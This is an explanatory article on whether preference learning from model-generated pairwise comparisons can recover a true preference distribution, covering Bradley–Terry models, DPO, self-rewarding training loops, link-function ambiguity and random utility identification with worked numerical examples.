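# Can a true preference distribution be identified from model-generated comparisons?

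## What does it mean to identify a preference distribution from model-generated comparisons?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that trains models on choices between options rather than on correct answers or numerical scores. Its most prominent use today is training language models. A language model produces two responses to a prompt, someone chooses the better one, and developers use many such choices to make responses like the chosen ones more probable. People used to make most of these choices, but other language models increasingly make them, and sometimes the model in training chooses between its own responses. When Anthropic announced a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it wrote that Claude itself constructs training data that include "rankings of possible responses". Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, says its Kimi K2 model acts as its own critic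 on tasks without a checkable answer, such as writing a research report.

Statisticians would call this an identification problem. A large number of choices may determine a single set of underlying preferences, or several incompatible sets may explain the choices equally well. In the second case, collecting more choices of the same kind will not show which set is right.

### Comparisons, rewards and policies

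A pairwise comparison is a record that one of two responses to the same prompt won. It has the form $(x, y^+, y^-)$: prompt, winner, loser. Developers like comparisons because people find it easier to choose than to give calibrated scores, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, point out. They also define the most that such records contain before anyone adds a theory. For each prompt and each pair of responses in the data, it is the share of records in which one beats the other:

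$$\text{share}_{ab} = \frac{W_{ab}}{W_{ab} + W_{ba}}$$

Here $W_{ab}$ is the probability that a record for the given prompt has response $a$ as its winner and response $b$ as its loser.

The Bradley–Terry model adds the theory. It attaches to each response a number $r(x,y)$, its utility, which stands for how good the response is to a rater, and it assumes that

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

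Equal utilities give a 50% chance of winning, a gap of about 0.41 gives 60%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. A utility used as a training signal is called a reward, and a reward model is a neural network that estimates these utilities. Developers fit it by making the recorded winners as probable as possible under the formula, which means minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$.

The language model in training is the policy: a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to each prompt. Developers usually want high reward without too much change from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, often the same model before this stage of training, so they maximize

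$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term is KL regularization. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the reference policy. The penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. The best policy under this objective multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by about 2.7.

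Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the formula for the best policy backwards, so that the reward becomes $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only differences of reward between responses to one prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that trains the policy on the pairs directly:

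$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Because of this cancellation, the comparisons also cannot identify the part of a utility that depends only on the prompt, but that part does not affect the best policy under this objective.

### One round of a self-labelling loop

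In a self-labelling loop, the policy supplies both the responses and the labels in every round. Much later work follows the pattern set by *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). Before the first round, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading responses. Human preferences entered through the grading examples, because a model drafted the grades and the researchers kept a draft only if its ranking of the responses matched the human annotators' ranking.

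1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts in the style of the human-written ones.
2. The policy sampled four responses to each prompt.
3. The same policy, now under a grading prompt with five criteria, scored each response from 0 to 5. It did this three times, and the researchers took the average.
4. The highest-scoring response became the winner of a preference pair and the lowest-scoring one the loser. If the two scores were equal, the researchers dropped the pair.
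5. DPO updated the policy on these pairs, 3,964 of them in the first round.
6. The updated policy took over both jobs, and the next round produced 6,942 pairs.

The fourth step discards a lot of information. A pair with scores of 5 and 1 becomes equivalent to a pair with scores of 3.3 and 3 in DPO, because each is recorded only as one winner and one loser. Under Bradley–Terry, the size of a utility gap determines how often one response beats the other, but a single label per pair doesn't record that frequency. Dropping ties also removes the cases in which the judge was indifferent.

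*AudioRSI* (2026) uses a different loop to train a model to reason about sound. A copy of the policy's weights compares each candidate with every other in its group, and the candidate receives a reward based on its average result. *AudioRSI* also rewards a correct final answer, which is an external signal, meaning information about the target that does not come from the model inside the loop. Developers must also choose the reference policy from which the KL penalty measures distance. Many reset it to the current policy as training proceeds, and *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) lists Kimi K1.5 and Kimi K2 among the systems that do so.

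*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the simplest version of the loop in theory. It drops the grading prompt, defines the reward for a response as the log-probability the current policy assigns it, and resets the reference every round. The loop takes in nothing from outside except the prompts and the starting model, so these and sampling noise determine what it converges to.

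### Who writes and who labels

The phrase "model-generated comparisons" covers arrangements that differ a good deal in what the labels are evidence of.

In the oldest kind of model-generated comparison, a model writes the responses and people label them. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as the usual pipeline. The labels carry information about people, and the model influences the data by determining which pairs they see. If the model almost never produces a certain kind of response, the data will contain little information about how people rate it.

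A separate model can also do the labelling. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a baseline in which an external reward model, Skywork-Reward-8B, chooses between the policy's responses. Such labels are evidence about the labelling model, and about people only to the extent that its training made its choices agree with theirs.

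A policy can also label its own responses, though in practice it is seldom the only judge. Yuan and colleagues decided when to stop training by having Claude 2, another company's model, compare successive checkpoints on 253 validation prompts, so Claude 2's judgments also affected which policy they carried forward.

### Identification, and two things it is not

*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of identification in econometrics, defines a quantity as identified when it is "uniquely determined from the observable population that generates the data". This means that unlimited data would be enough to determine its value. Two models are observationally equivalent if they assign the same probabilities to the observable data. If two such models give different values for a quantity, that quantity is not identified. It may still be partially identified, which means that the data rule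 out some values but leave more than one possible.

Dufour and Hsiao (2007) give a simple example in *Identification*. A variable is normally distributed with mean $\mu_1 - \mu_2$. With enough observations, we can estimate this difference as precisely as we like, but we can't determine $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ individually, because infinitely many pairs of values have the same difference. An extra assumption, such as $\mu_2 = 3\mu_1$, would determine both, but it has to come from somewhere other than the observations.

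Coin flips are a closer analogy to preferences. Suppose a record of a billion flips shows 60% heads. It could have come from one biased coin flipped a billion times, or from a billion coins flipped once each, 60% of them with heads on both sides and 40% with tails on both sides. A longer record of the same kind would not distinguish between these explanations.

Flipping each coin twice, and noting which flips belong together, does separate them:

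| What the bag holds | Two heads | One of each | Two tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every coin lands heads 60% of the time | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| 60% two-headed coins, 40% two-tailed coins | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Half land heads 40% of the time, half 80% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 80% fair coins, 20% two-headed coins | 40% | 40% | 20% |

It takes a third flip per coin to tell the last two bags apart, and even then the results differ only slightly, with three heads for 28.8% of the coins in one bag and 30% in the other. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, prove more generally that with $t$ flips per coin, the results depend only on the first $t$ moments of the distribution of biases (the average bias, the average squared bias, and so on up to the power $t$). They also show that for any number of coins and any method of estimation, the expected error exceeds $1/(4t)$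 for some bag. The error is the average distance by which one would have to shift the estimated biases to turn them into the true ones. With one flip per coin, this lower bound is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Now let each coin be a rater choosing between the same two responses, A and B, with heads meaning that the rater picks A. If A wins 60% of the time, every rater may have a 60% chance of picking A, or 60% of raters may always pick A while the rest always pick B. Bradley–Terry gives both populations the same utility gap of 0.41. When the comparisons are anonymous, so nobody knows which ones came from the same rater, the data resemble one flip per coin.

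"Preference distribution" is ambiguous. Rafailov and colleagues use it for the probability that one response is chosen over another, which unlimited comparisons reveal for every pair in the data. It can also mean the distribution of differing preferences across raters, which even unlimited comparisons may not identify.

Estimation error is a more familiar problem that can look like a failure of identification. It comes from having too little data. After 100 coin flips, an estimate of the heads rate has a standard error of about five percentage points; after 10,000, it is about half a point. Pukdee and colleagues treat estimation error separately from identification. They prove that with unlimited data, fitting Bradley–Terry recovers the choice probabilities whenever these have the Bradley–Terry form, and then work out how fast the error shrinks in finite samples. Dufour and Hsiao note that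 estimates of an unidentified parameter do not converge to the truth as the sample grows.

Optimization failure means that the training algorithm stopped at settings that fit the data worse than others it could have reached. A better algorithm or a fresh start can fix this, but the coin example shows that the ambiguity can remain. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, fit a distribution of coin biases by maximum likelihood. The problem is convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck in a false optimum. The best-fitting frequencies of head counts are unique, but many different distributions of biases can produce them.

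All three problems can occur together in a language model. Accurate prediction of new comparisons is good evidence against the first two, but it provides no evidence about identification, because observationally equivalent models predict new comparisons equally well.

### Whose preferences count as the true ones

The remaining ambiguity is in the word "true". It could refer to the distribution of preferences in a specified human population. It could also refer to the judge model's own stable dispositions, meaning its probabilities of picking each response, to the extent that they stay the same under changes that ought not to matter, such as the order of the responses or the wording of the grading prompt. Or it could refer to an ideal standard that neither the people nor the judge state directly, such as what people would prefer if they were better informed.

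People's current preferences can differ from an ideal standard. Rafailov and colleagues mention a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers may want a model to know about the misconception, but they certainly don't want it to assert the misconception in half of its answers. A policy that reproduced the population's beliefs perfectly would therefore fail the ideal standard. Yuan and colleagues argue that human preferences may cap what a model can learn and that "superhuman" agents need superhuman feedback. Their argument makes sense only if the target is something other than what people currently choose. Anthropic has written down an ideal in its constitution, which it treats as the final authority on how Claude should behave, but it warns of a "gap between intention and reality" in the trained models.

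The prospects for identifying the judge's dispositions are comparatively good, because a developer can give the same judge the same pair and grading prompt as many times as the budget allows, and so estimate how often it prefers each response. It is less clear whether the judge has a single set of dispositions to identify. Zhou and colleagues measured the preferences of one 7-billion-parameter model in two ways, from its verdicts as a judge and from the reward implicit in its DPO training. The two measures disagreed on between 48% and 52% of pairs in every round, about the rate expected by chance. The result may not carry over to stronger judges, since the model is small by current standards and the implicit reward partly reflects labels from the previous round. In a training loop, the judge also changes with every update, so any description of its preferences has to specify the round.

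A human population's preferences are harder to identify than the judge's own. Even if we know exactly that a judge picks A 60% of the time, 90% of people might prefer A, or 30%. Ruling out either possibility requires human labels or an assumption about how the judge's choices relate to people's preferences. Identifying an ideal standard requires a further assumption about how the judge or the population relates to that ideal.

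Published work does not always keep the three targets separate. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) looks for the grading rubric that best approximates "the underlying human preference distribution", but then defines the best rubric using an "ideal preference model", for which it substitutes a highly capable language model judge. The substitution is harmless if the judge agrees with people and people agree with the ideal. The method also discards rubrics that fail to reproduce the original preference labels, which partly ties it to human preferences when people labelled the dataset. When a model supplied the labels, this check measures agreement between one model and another.

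## If one utility function produced the comparisons, how much of it can be recovered?

The most favourable case for recovering preferences is one in which a single utility function lies behind every comparison, Bradley–Terry describes exactly how it produces choices, and the data are unlimited. The win rate of each compared pair then gives the utility gap directly, as the log-odds of winning:

$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}}$$

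Here $p_{AB}$ is the probability that A beats B. If A wins 73.1% of the time, its utility is 1 higher than B's.

### One constant for each connected set

Utility gaps add up along a chain. If A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, then A is 2 above C, even if nobody compared A with C. In a comparison graph, each response is a point and a line joins any two responses that were compared. If the lines connect every response to every other, directly or through intermediate responses, the win rates determine all the utilities up to one additive constant, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Statisticians usually fix the constant by setting one utility to zero or making all the utilities sum to zero. If the graph falls into separate pieces, each piece has its own constant, and the comparisons contain no information about how utilities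 in one piece relate to those in another.

Each comparison used to train a language model is between two responses to the same prompt, so the data always fall into separate pieces, one per prompt. If a reward model gives 3 to an answer about cooking and 2 to an answer about tax law, the data do not support the conclusion that the cooking answer is better. *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for learning from the strength of preferences, notes that the same problem applies to whole domains. If no training comparison pairs code with another kind of text, there is no basis for comparing their utilities.

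An assumption about the form of the utility function can connect what is recovered from different prompts. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) studies utilities that are a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. If the features were accuracy and brevity, and their weights were assumed to be the same for every prompt, comparisons on a few prompts could reveal the weights for all of them. The weight of a feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic, would still be unknown. Neural reward models also share parameters across prompts, but in a way that is much harder to write down. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that existing statistical theory does not apply to them directly, since a single network has to score all the prompt–response pairs.

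Finite data add a further condition, which Fang and colleagues cite from Ford (1957). A unique, finite best fit exists if and only if, however we divide the responses into two groups, some response in each group beats some response in the other at least once. A response that never loses has no finite best-fitting utility, because the likelihood keeps increasing as its utility rises. The self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues fails this condition on every prompt, since each prompt contributes one pair with one label. The size of the fitted gap between the two responses therefore depends on things other than the label, such as the parameters that prompts share, regularization and when training stops.

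### The scale depends on an assumed link

A link function turns a utility gap into a probability of preference. Bradley–Terry uses the logistic function, and the older Thurstone model uses the cumulative normal distribution. Both are consistent with a rater who perceives each utility with a random error and picks the response that seems better. The link is then the cumulative distribution of the difference between the two errors.

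Song, Qu and colleagues (2026) note in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* that if the error distribution is unknown, multiplying all the utilities and errors by the same positive number changes no choices. The unit of utility is therefore a convention. A utility gap of 1 gives the higher-utility option a 73.1% chance of being chosen under the logistic link and an 84.1% chance under the standard normal link.

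The choice of link also affects predictions about pairs that nobody has compared. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each 73.1% of the time:

| Link | Gap that gives 73.1% | Twice that gap | Prediction for A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.00 | 2.00 | 88.1% |
| Normal | 0.62 | 1.23 | 89.1% |
| Cauchy (allows occasional very large errors) | 0.89 | 1.77 | 83.7% |

The logistic and normal predictions are so close that their difference would reach two standard errors only after about 4,000 direct comparisons of A with C. If we assume only that the link is increasing and treats the two responses symmetrically, the probability that A is preferred to C could be anything between 73.1% and 100%.

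Direct comparisons of A with C also make the link testable. Without them, every link in the table fits the data perfectly. Fang and colleagues count $n-1$ free utility gaps for $n$ responses and $n(n-1)/2$ win probabilities across all pairs. A test needs more win probabilities than gaps, which a comparison graph without loops doesn't provide. If each prompt contributes only one pair, the link can't be tested one prompt at a time.

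Makur and Singh (2025, *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*) developed a test of whether a given link fits a set of comparisons. They fit the utilities on half of the comparisons, then use the other half to estimate how far the true win probabilities are from the fitted ones. They tried the logistic and normal links on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. For small groups of chatbots, the estimated distance exceeded the rejection threshold in only about 10% of random splits of the data under either link. With 21 chatbots, it did so in about 60%. These results give reason to doubt both links for large groups, but little reason to prefer one over the other. The test covers only pairs that people have compared.

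Another option is to estimate the link. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) alternates between fitting utilities for a given link and fitting the best non-decreasing link for those utilities. This can improve predictions, but the fitted link may be flat in places, so that two players with different ratings are each predicted to have a 50% chance of beating the other. The procedure may also stop at a solution that is not the best.

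Song and colleagues give conditions under which the utilities are identifiable even when the link function is unknown. Besides the comparisons, the conditions require a continuous variable that influences choices, is independent of the errors and ranges widely enough to outweigh any combination of utility gap and error. For raters, it might be a cash bonus for picking a particular response. In one example where the range is inadequate, the errors lie between −1 and 1 and the variable is always below −2 or above 2. The variable then determines every outcome, so a utility gap of 1 produces the same data as any smaller positive gap. If the variable can take all values from −5 to 5, this ambiguity disappears.

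Even without such a variable, the data can determine more than the order of the utilities if the same increasing link applies to every pair. In the worked example, the two equal win rates imply that B's utility is halfway between A's and C's, whatever the link. The data determine only the order if the amount of error varies freely from pair to pair, or if there is no error. For example, if a judge model always prefers A to B, the 100% win rate is consistent with any positive utility gap, and repeating the comparison adds no information about its size.

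Pairwise comparisons also cannot distinguish all error distributions. The Gumbel distribution, which has a long right tail, and its mirror image, which has a long left tail, both lead to the logistic link, but they can give different predictions when someone chooses among three responses. *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* (Yellott, 1980) examines when ranking data cannot distinguish such models.

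### Utility, rationality and attention

The link is one part of a larger assumption about how people get from what they value to what they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this process a planner. A planner takes a reward function and returns behaviour, so it includes all of a person's biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can return the observed behaviour whatever the reward.

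For a rater who picks A over B 73.1% of the time, the possibilities include these:

- The rater values A more by 1 and tends to choose what they value.
- The rater values B more by 1 and tends to choose what they don't value.
- The rater values A and B equally and has a habit of picking A.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule out the strange explanations by favouring simpler ones. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward function. Given a description of the behaviour, the habit explanation takes only a few extra lines of code, so it is close to the simplest explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds very little code, so the true explanation and its exact opposite are about equally complex. They conjecture that a realistic account is longer than the strange ones, because it has to include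 details such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the true account is the shortest. They conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions" about what people value or how they reason, which observation alone cannot supply.

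For pairwise comparisons, some of these assumptions are easy to accept. People whom a developer asks to pick the better response are unlikely to pick the worse one systematically. It is much less safe to assume that they notice everything that matters, or that nothing else influences them. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models these problems by writing the log-odds of a choice as

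$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the utility gap that the rater would perceive after full deliberation, $\beta \geq 0$ is the attention the rater gives to the pair, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as a habit of picking the first response. A 50% win rate can mean that two responses are about equally good. It can also mean that one is much worse in a way that is hard to notice, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer.

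Suppose there is no default tendency. A gap of 2 with attention 0.5 gives log-odds of 1, and so does a gap of 10 with attention 0.1. Xing expresses this ambiguity through the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the probability of a label is to small changes in the unknown parameters. For one comparison with win probability $q$ and unknown $\Delta$ and $\beta$, it is

$$q(1-q)\begin{pmatrix}\beta^2 & \beta\Delta\\ \beta\Delta & \Delta^2\end{pmatrix}$$

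This matrix has rank at most one, but there are two unknowns, attention and the gap. We can increase attention slightly and reduce the gap to compensate without changing the probability of the label. Repeating the comparison multiplies the matrix by a constant, so its rank stays the same.

Comparing more pairs doesn't help if each pair has its own attention level and default. Xing proves that any set of utilities and any attention levels can reproduce all the win rates exactly if the defaults are free to vary. If the defaults are fixed at zero, any utilities that put each compared pair in the right order can reproduce the win rates, so again only the order can be recovered.

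If raters are equally attentive to every pair, their attentiveness only rescales the utilities, whose scale was already arbitrary. A consistent bias is a bigger problem. Suppose raters favour a confident tone, and this adds 0.5 to the apparent utility of every confident response. The comparisons will still fit Bradley–Terry perfectly, so no test of fit can detect that the recovered utilities include the bonus for confidence.

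Even when attention is known, low attention makes comparisons much less informative. By Xing's lower bound, identifying the better of two responses with at most a 5% chance of error requires at least 4 labels when the gap and attention are both 1. With the same gap but attention of 0.1, it requires at least 325.

### What the fit recovers when the model is wrong

Pukdee and colleagues begin with the share of records in which one response beats another, which they call the conditional preference distribution, and ask when Bradley–Terry can represent it. With $W_{ab}$ again standing for the probability that a record has $a$ as its winner and $b$ as its loser, the condition is that every response has some positive number $h$ such that

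$$\frac{W_{ab}}{W_{ba}} = \frac{h_a}{h_b}$$

for all compared pairs.

The condition always holds if winners and losers are drawn independently, given the prompt, from two separate sources, $p_+$ and $p_-$. The utility of a response is then $\log\,(p_+/p_-)$. A developer can create such data by having one model write all the winners and another write all the losers. If the first model writes A 60% of the time and B 40%, and the second writes A 30% of the time and B 70%, then A wins 77.8% of the comparisons between A and B. Bradley–Terry fits these comparisons perfectly even though nobody has judged either response, and the recovered utility measures only how much more likely the first model is than the second to write a given response.

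Conversely, whenever Bradley–Terry fits, two independent sources could have produced the same shares. Pukdee and colleagues therefore treat strong dependence between winners and losers as a warning sign, for example when someone makes the winner by editing the loser. The self-rewarding loop also produces dependent pairs, because it uses the highest- and lowest-scoring responses from one batch. Dependence doesn't prove that Bradley–Terry is wrong, because dependent data can also have shares that fit it.

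When the condition fails, training still produces utilities. Pukdee and colleagues show that these minimize the average KL divergence between the true win probabilities and the predicted ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. As a result, the fitted utilities can depend on which pairs were sampled. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. With unlimited data, Bradley–Terry gives these utilities, shifted to sum to zero:

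| Share of comparisons (A–B, B–C, C–A) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.44 | 0 | −0.44 |
| 10%, 45%, 45% | −0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 45%, 10%, 45% | 0 | −0.44 | 0.44 |

Any of the three responses can rank first. In the second row, the fit predicts that A beats C 71% of the time, although A loses to C 70% of the time. In a self-labelling loop, the policy determines which pairs occur, so the fitted utilities could change from one round to the next even if the judge's choices did not.

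The ranking can be wrong even when the majority preferences don't form a cycle. In an example from Xing, the true utilities of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and raters attend more closely to some pairs than to others. A beats both B and C 59.9% of the time, and B beats C 88.1% of the time, so every majority favours the better response. When all pairs are sampled equally, Bradley–Terry still ranks B above A, with utilities of 1.11 and 0.98 relative to C. B ranks higher because of its large margin over C, which reflects how easy that comparison was.

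No other link would fit this example. If the win probability depends only on the utility gap, through one increasing link, the comparisons must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The example violates this condition because A beats C less often than B does. Bradley–Terry is stricter and requires the log-odds to sum to zero around every loop in the comparison graph.

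Xing tested this stricter condition on 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes covering 74 pairs of chatbots. The part of the log-odds that no utility function can represent made up 4.2% of their weighted sum of squares, while sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average ($p = 0.008$). The violation seems real but small, since it reduces Bradley–Terry's predictive information by only about 0.001 bits per comparison after a correction for noise. The result doesn't show that limited attention is responsible, because combining votes from many people and prompts can also produce cycles.

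More data will not remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues trained a small network on artificial comparisons, some of which followed Bradley–Terry and some of which did not. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned utilities were close to the best Bradley–Terry approximation in both cases, but the average error in the predicted win probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the comparisons followed Bradley–Terry and 6.6 when they did not.

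### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues find that, with finite data, how well training recovers the order of responses depends on two quantities. One is the margin, the true utility gap between two responses. The estimated order is correct if the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the margin, so larger margins tolerate more error.

Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs cover the differences that matter at test time. For two candidate utility functions $f$ and $g$, consider the ratio

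$$\frac{\text{average of } (\text{gap under } f - \text{gap under } g)^2 \text{ over compared pairs}}{\text{variance of } f - g \text{ over test responses to the same prompt}}$$

Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over all candidates, and the bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to it. If connectivity is zero because two candidates agree on every compared pair but differ on the test responses, they cannot be told apart even with unlimited data. When every response has its own free utility, this happens exactly when the comparison graph is disconnected. If only a few comparisons hold the graph together, connectivity is low, and the utilities are identifiable but take a lot of data to estimate.

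Pukdee and colleagues also measured both quantities on real data. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, including UltraFeedback, and tested them all on UltraFeedback pairs that a separate reward model had relabelled.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
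| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two datasets that focus on safety despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. But PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF even though it had lower values of both, and four datasets are too few to establish a pattern. Since a model supplied the test labels, accuracy here means agreement with that model.

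### Comparisons as evidence of a distribution over responses

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, offer a different account of what the comparisons reveal. They assume that an annotator has an implicit preference distribution $p^*$, which assigns a probability to every possible response, and that

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p^*(A)}{p^*(A) + p^*(B)}$$

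This is Bradley–Terry with utility equal to $\log p^*$, and it makes reward learning a form of density estimation, which means estimating a probability distribution from data. It also removes the arbitrary constant, because probabilities must sum to one. For example, if A, B and C are the only responses to a prompt, A beats B 73.1% of the time, and B beats C at the same rate, their probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%.

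The extra precision comes from the assumed choice rule. Dumoulin and colleagues consider this rule unrealistic for text, because longer responses usually have lower probabilities simply from containing more words. They tested this with a simulated annotator whose $p^*$ was a language model trained only on long sentences. Under the assumed rule, the annotator preferred short sentences to long ones 97% of the time. When they divided each log-probability by sentence length before comparing, the figure fell to 5%.

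The same annotator's choices can therefore imply opposite rankings of two responses under $p^*$, depending on which rule we assume. Suppose A has 20 tokens (words or parts of words), B has 10, and A wins 73.1% of the time. Under the original rule, A is 2.7 times as probable as B. Under the length-adjusted rule, the average log-probability per token could be −2 for A and −3 for B, giving totals of −40 and −30 and making B about 22,000 times as probable as A. If we read DPO's policy as an estimate of $p^*$, DPO corresponds to another rule, in which the annotator scores each response by how much more probable it is under $p^*$ than under the reference model.

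All these rules assume a single annotator. In another simulation by Dumoulin and colleagues, one annotator liked iced coffee and another liked hot coffee, and the data did not record who made each choice. A model trained as if one annotator had made all the choices learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator wanted.

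## If people rank responses differently, can the distribution of rankings be recovered?

Someone who likes iced coffee and someone who likes hot coffee rank the same drinks differently, so no single utility function describes them both. The random utility model, which Block and Marschak (1959) set out in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, instead gives a probability to every possible ranking. Faced with a menu, meaning a set of available options, a person picks the option that comes highest in their ranking. The probability of choosing $x$ from a menu $A$ is then the total share of the rankings that put $x$ above everything else in $A$:

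$$P(x \mid A) = \sum_{\text{rankings with } x \text{ at the top of } A} s(\text{ranking})$$

Here $s$ is the share of the population with a given ranking. Lin (2026) explains in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* that the model can describe either a population in which each person has one ranking and people differ, or one person whose ranking varies from occasion to occasion. In both cases, the identification problem is whether the choice frequencies determine the shares.

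### Three responses

Suppose that in one population all six rankings of responses a, b and c are equally common, while in another half the people rank them abc (a first, c last) and the other half cba. Both populations split 50–50 on every pair, as does any other population in which each ranking is as common as its reverse. So if every pair splits 50–50, the share of people who rank them abc could be anything from 0 to 50%.

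We can tell the two populations apart by asking people to choose the best of the three responses. If all six rankings are equally common, each response gets a third of the choices. If people are split evenly between the rankings abc and cba, a and c each get half and nobody chooses b.

With this extra question, three responses pose no identification problem. Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011), in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices*, give the formula for each ranking's share. For abc it is

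$$s(abc) = P(b \mid \{b,c\}) - P(b \mid \{a,b,c\}).$$

The people who rank a over b over c are exactly those who choose b over c but stop choosing b once a is available. Their share of the population is the share who choose b from {b, c} minus the share who choose b from {a, b, c}. This is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 when all rankings are equally common and 1/2 − 0 = 1/2 when people are split evenly between abc and cba. A dataset that contains only pairwise comparisons doesn't measure the second share.

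### Fishburn's four responses

With four responses, even choices from every menu may not be enough. The standard example comes from Fishburn (1998), and Turansick (2021) analyses it in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*. To make it concrete, suppose that a and b are accurate answers while c and d are inaccurate, and that a and c are formal in tone while b and d are casual. Everyone cares most about accuracy, but people differ about tone:

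| Population | Half the people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | abcd (always prefer formal) | badc (always prefer casual) |
| Switching | abdc (formal if accurate, casual if not) | bacd (casual if accurate, formal if not) |

The two populations have no ranking in common, yet they make the same choices on all 11 menus of two or more responses. If a and b are both available, half of each population picks a and half picks b. If only one of them is available, everyone picks it. If neither is available, half picks c and half picks d.

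The two populations differ in which preferences occur in the same person. In the consistent population, everyone who prefers a to b also prefers c to d, while in the switching population, nobody who prefers a to b prefers c to d. Choice frequencies show how many people have each preference, but not how many have both.

There are 24 rankings of four responses. Their shares must sum to one, which leaves 23 free parameters. The six pairs provide six probabilities. The four menus of three responses add two independent probabilities each, and the full menu adds three, for a total of 17. The gap grows quickly with the number of responses:

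| Responses | Free parameters | Probabilities from pairs | Independent probabilities from all menus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 23 | 6 | 17 |
| 5 | 119 | 10 | 49 |
| 9 | 362,879 | 36 | 1,793 |

For $n$ responses, the last column equals $(n-2)2^{n-1}+1$, which follows from a theorem by Chambers and Turansick in *The limits of identification in discrete choice*.

### What the choices do identify

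Falmagne (1978) worked out exactly what choices from every menu determine. For a menu $A$ and a response $x$ in it, let $q(x,A)$ be the share of people who rank everything outside $A$ above $x$, and $x$ above everything else in $A$. This share equals an expression known as the Block–Marschak polynomial:

$$q(x,A) = \sum_{B \supseteq A} (-1)^{|B \setminus A|}\, P(x \mid B)$$

The sum covers every menu $B$ that contains all of $A$, and the sign alternates with the number of responses added. With four responses, for example, the share of people who rank both a and b above c, and c above d, is

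$$P(c \mid \{c,d\}) - P(c \mid \{a,c,d\}) - P(c \mid \{b,c,d\}) + P(c \mid \{a,b,c,d\}).$$

We start with the people who choose c over d. We subtract those who would still choose c if a were also available, and those who would still choose c if b were. Both groups include the people who would choose c from the full menu, so we add those people back once. This leaves the people who rank both a and b above c, and c above d.

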